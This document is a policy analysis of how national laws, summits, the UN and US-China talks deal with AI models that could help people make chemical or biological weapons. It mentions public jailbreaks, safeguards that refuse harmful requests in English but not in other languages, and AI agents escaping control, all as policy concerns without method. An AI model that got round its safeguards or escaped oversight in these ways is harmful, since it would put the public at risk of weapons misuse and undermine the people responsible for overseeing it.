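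In California, whether a company can legally release a model with this weakness depends on the company's own framework. If the framework rules out the release, going ahead would break the law, but the company could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework allows the release, the company has to publish a summary of its assessment but does not have to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for not requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

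After a model is released, someone might publish a new jailbreak that thousands of people try without anyone being hurt. California's list of reportable incidents does not clearly include this, because most of the categories require an injury or death. The EU Code doesn't treat every jailbreak as a serious incident either, but it requires the company to keep monitoring the model and, if the risk is no longer acceptable, to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

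Suppose someone uses the model's advice to make a toxin that kills ten people. The EU Code gives the company ten days to report a death once it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But California's duty covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as involving more than 50 victims, so the company could argue that this attack was too small to report.

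The company would probably report it anyway, since police would already be investigating. A report about the jailbreak before anyone died would be more useful, but California does not clearly require one.

### China and Britain

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow interim rules. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The accompanying technical standards mostly cover content such as political material, discrimination and privacy violations. They include tests of whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, but these tests measure only its safeguards.

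China's AI Safety Governance Framework sets out risks and countermeasures for AI developers, but it is not a law and has no penalties of its own. The first version, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version, from September 2025, warned that governments could lose control over this knowledge if developers manage training data and AI search tools badly.

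The interim rules also exclude companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer that only publishes model weights for others to download may therefore face fewer checks than one that runs a chatbot. People abroad can download those weights too, so other countries have a direct interest in whether Chinese regulators extend the rules to these developers.

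Britain has no law specifically regulating the most advanced AI models. In July 2024 the new government said it would seek legislation for their developers, but it had not introduced a bill by late 2026. British law already makes it a crime to develop chemical or biological weapons, with or without AI, but it does not require AI developers to test what information their models can provide, publish a safety plan or tell the government about a jailbreak.

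### What the computing thresholds miss

The thresholds are meant to single out the most capable models, but they are becoming less selective. The experts who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the higher American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

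The thresholds can also miss capable models that developers trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, according to a standard estimate based on its published size and training data, which is below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate such a model, but the states have no similar power. California requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

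Biological design tools are a larger gap. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and suitable for many different tasks, and the EU's guidance on general-purpose models uses the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. Evo 2, a biological model, generates none of these. Training it took roughly 20 times as much computing as the biological threshold in Biden's order, but the model came out a month after Trump revoked the order. None of the laws compared here has a similar threshold for biological models, so a developer could release a powerful tool for designing viruses without filing a risk assessment under any of them.

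With a lower computing threshold for biological models, governments would at least know which tools exist. A tool's capabilities also depend heavily on its training data, so a rule could combine a low threshold with a question about whether the developer used sensitive data on human viruses.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have publicly fined a developer under these laws for neglecting chemical or biological risk. It is too early to tell whether the laws work, because California's has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026, and the other two states' laws have not yet taken effect.

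Much of the reporting is also confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although the state's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028. Until then, the public will depend mainly on what companies publish and what employees reveal.

### Arguments for and against binding rules

Supporters of binding rules say that voluntary promises are least reliable under intense competition. A company that delays a model to improve its biological safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law gives both companies the same duty, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. California's legislature also found that some developers were disclosing too little for the government and the public to judge the risk.

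Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison is a fair argument for having rules, but it is less helpful in deciding what they should require. Engineers can crash a car and measure the damage, but there is no agreed test for how much a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

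Opponents cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. They argue that a law naming a specific test would soon be out of date, and that companies might train their models to pass it. Trade groups also warned that the Illinois bill could increase liability, rely on unsettled standards and harm open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

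The complaint about open-source work is partly justified. Developers cannot recall published weights, so strict duties could discourage them from publishing models that many researchers rely on. But when a model gives real help with weapons, the inability to recall it is also the best reason to assess it before release.

The states avoided the problem of outdated tests by letting companies write their own frameworks. But companies can be fined for falling short of their promises, which gives them a reason to promise little. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum, such as testing every new model with its safeguards off and having outside specialists review the results. They could update the tests without changing the law.

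California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, far less than a delayed release might cost. Larger fines are harder to ignore, but they only work if a government can collect them. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, including foreign developers. But collecting a fine from a company with no office, bank account or customers in the United States would be difficult.

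## What have governments agreed together outside the treaties?

Governments agree that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but they have not agreed on how much help is unacceptable or what to do about a model that provides that much. They need some joint answer because national laws have little effect on a model that a foreign company trains and publishes. Since 2023, governments have issued declarations at four summits, linked their testing institutes, backed a scientific report and created a UN panel on AI. None of these steps obliges a government or a developer to act on this risk. Resolution 1540 does bind governments, but the Security Council adopted it in 2004 and did not design it to address AI.

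### Four summits

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration. In it, the governments said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they did not name weapons (AI Safety Summit, 2023).

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, had been more direct two days earlier. Its voluntary code asked AI developers to look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways AI could make weapons easier for non-state actors to develop. Several large developers have since published reports on how they follow the code.

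The clearest summit text is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540.

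"Meaningfully assist" is close to what researchers call uplift. The ministers also considered what a model can do "without appropriate mitigations", which in practice means with its safeguards off. But they did not cover help to states, and they referred to the treaties only "in accordance with each state's obligations", so signing gave governments no new duties.

| Text | Who joined | What it covers on these weapons |
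|---|---|---|
| G7 code for developers, October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | Asks developers to look for chemical and biological risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Concern about biotechnology |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the EU | Help to non-state actors as a severe risk; the two treaties and Resolution 1540 |
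| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, and the EU | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Nothing specific |

In Paris, governments concentrated on access to AI, jobs and the environment. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the statement did not deal adequately with national security. The United States objected instead to excessive regulation, which Vice President JD Vance told the summit could kill a young industry.

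At the New Delhi summit, the United States and the United Kingdom again joined the summit declaration, which was about spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary measures for security. More governments joined than at any earlier summit, probably because the text committed them to less. China has never signed a summit text that names chemical or biological weapons, although its own AI Safety Governance Framework warns about both.

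### The thresholds from Seoul

The ministers in Seoul also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. Their stated "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, about nine months later. Governments do not appear to have agreed on a shared threshold then or since.

Companies set their own risk limits instead. Sixteen developers promised at Seoul to define the level of risk they would not accept and to explain how they would stay below it. The leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) noted these commitments and stressed developers' particular responsibility. The later EU and California laws still let each company choose most of its own limits.

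A shared threshold would be hard to write. Governments could, for example, agree to bar companies from releasing any model that doubles a novice's odds of making a dangerous virus. But the 2025 laboratory trial with novices would more likely than not have missed an effect of that size, so a company could run a similar trial, find no significant difference and release a model that was over the limit. A threshold based on written tests would be cheaper to check but would not cover laboratory skill.

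Secrecy also makes it hard to agree on a threshold. A useful one would probably depend on which steps most would-be attackers fail at, and the governments that know most about this learned it from old weapons programmes. They are unlikely to put it in a document for 27 countries. Governments could more easily agree on a minimum set of tests and keep the questions secret. That would make results easier to compare, even if governments disagreed about which were acceptable.

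### A network that changed its name

Leaders at Seoul also backed cooperation between government institutes. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China was not a member.

The network's early joint tests were mainly about how to test models. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models to see whether their results matched. Small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. In the second, they tested safeguards in ten languages, because a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. The third examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

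None of these three exercises was designed to test knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. The British and American institutes ran biology tests together in late 2024, but they did so outside the network, as two partners that already share secrets. Ten members could not easily do the same, because each would need staff cleared to see the questions. They could still use harmless examples to compare how they recruit novices for a trial or how they mark a laboratory protocol.

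In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the American institute's name did in June, and describes a narrower job. Agreement on how to measure a model's abilities would help governments assess the risk from these weapons, and it may be easier to keep the United States involved in a technical group than in one that seems to be preparing rules. But the network has no authority over what a developer does about a bad result.

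### What the scientists told governments

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. TIME magazine reported that the United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

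The experts found that general AI systems can give detailed information relevant to making biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. They were much less sure how much this raises the actual risk, because producing a weapon is difficult in practice.

The report cites a survey of 375 biological design tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Many of the others may be harmless, but the figure suggests that governments would find few controls to build on if they decided to regulate the riskier ones.

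The report contains no policy recommendations, which helps experts from rival countries work on it together. It gives governments a common account of the evidence and leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. The evidence changes too quickly for an annual report to stay current, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025.

### Bodies that already deal with weapons

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction funds practical projects, such as better locks and record-keeping in laboratories that store dangerous microbes. The G8 launched it in Canada in 2002 and aimed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, at first mostly to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. It helped Russia destroy its chemical weapons. The other members suspended Russia from the G8 in 2014, and the G7 now leads the partnership, which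 includes about 30 countries and the EU.

The Global Partnership does not appear to have published a joint commitment on AI. Its usual work would still help, because laboratories that track their samples are harder to steal from, even for a thief advised by a chatbot. Members could also pay for DNA-screening software in countries whose suppliers can't afford it, or train officials to investigate companies' reports of suspicious users. Each country chooses which projects to fund, so none has to wait for the whole group to agree.

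The Resolution 1540 committee, by contrast, has a binding resolution behind it but little money. In 2016 the Security Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out the resolution. A government can reasonably read this as a request to check whether its laws cover someone who builds a weapon with AI. The committee also matches countries that want help with those that offer it, so a ministry could ask for advice on drafting such a law and a member of the Global Partnership could pay for that advice.

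### The United Nations and the American objection

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together to discuss it, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

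Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so a national weapons programme falls outside their work. The panel could presumably still examine how a terrorist might misuse a commercial chatbot. The division is awkward in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a military laboratory may use the same design tool. The advisory body that BWC members have been negotiating would not have this limit.

The United States has opposed much of this. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military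 SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but accepted that people had to watch it.

Some of the American arguments are strong. UN negotiations are slow, and at the BWC talks a few governments have held up proposals that most members support. A global regulator might also need access to company secrets that the United States would not want China or Russia to see. But the scientific panel has no power over any company, so the objection to central control is a weak reason to vote against the panel. A better reason would be that the panel could make it easier to create a regulator later.

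Countries that want a larger UN role point out that most governments have no say in AI initiatives outside the UN. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted seven prominent ones and found that 118 countries belonged to none. Many of these countries have no major AI developer and no institute that can test a model. They could still suffer an attack planned with an American or Chinese model, or an epidemic started by such an attack.

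The Security Council could go much further than the General Assembly. In 2004 it imposed requirements on every state concerning weapons materials, and in principle it could also require every state to make leading AI developers test for chemical and biological misuse. That would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto, and the United States is unlikely to allow such a requirement while it rejects much weaker measures. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no obligations, and the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution on AI afterwards.

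### What the United States and China announced

Two days after that briefing, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) calls this arrangement the first declared framework for the two leading AI powers to contact each other directly about AI incidents. The White House document did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or what would count as an incident.

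Both governments say the arrangement is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, but they use different names for it. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and it was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the American account, both leaders also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, and said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

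Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of US-China talks on AI in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said the next round was set for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December neither government seemed to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place.

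The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against its safety risks and said it must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times. Bessent said the two men had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this.

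Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement is consistent with his opposition to global regulation, since a deal between two presidents leaves the UN out.

### Are these weapons on the agenda?

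Neither the US nor China has publicly put chemical or biological weapons on the agenda for their AI talks. Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state actors. In November he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* includes bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but that is the reporters' description.

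Chinese commentary suggests the same. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed likely topics for the November talks: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how to involve more countries. Its examples were deepfakes and models that escape control. A common definition of "major risk" could include help with weapons, and a discussion of testing would almost certainly turn to biology eventually. Each side would then have to decide how much to reveal about its own tests.

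Most experts who have discussed the channel also have cyber incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes deliberate attacks that use AI, which would cover a terrorist attack carried out with a chatbot's help.

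Suppose someone in the Philippines kills ten people with a toxin, and police find that he used a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers. This would not meet Triolo's trigger, because no agent broke into anything. It might meet Chan's, and it would meet Sisson's. China could question the developer and the United States could obtain the server records, so each could get information the other needed. The channel could also help them establish that neither government was behind the attack.

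Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Neither country has a national rule that clearly requires a report in a case like this one, and a hotline would be of little use if the officials at each end had not heard about the incident.

The channel could help more before anyone was hurt. The British and American institutes showed with Kimi K3 that they can sometimes test a Chinese model before its weights are public. If testers found that an unreleased model gave dangerous biological advice, American officials could privately warn the Chinese government while the company still had time to delay the release. China could do the same with an American model if it had access to one. Either side might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to hold back a competitor, so the warning would have to come with some evidence.

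Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be much closer to the Seoul thresholds than a hotline is, and would involve the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China thinks it can still catch up.

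On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China objected, but the presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. Triolo thinks an incident channel could also survive periods of tension, but only if each government trusts the other to protect the sensitive information it shares.
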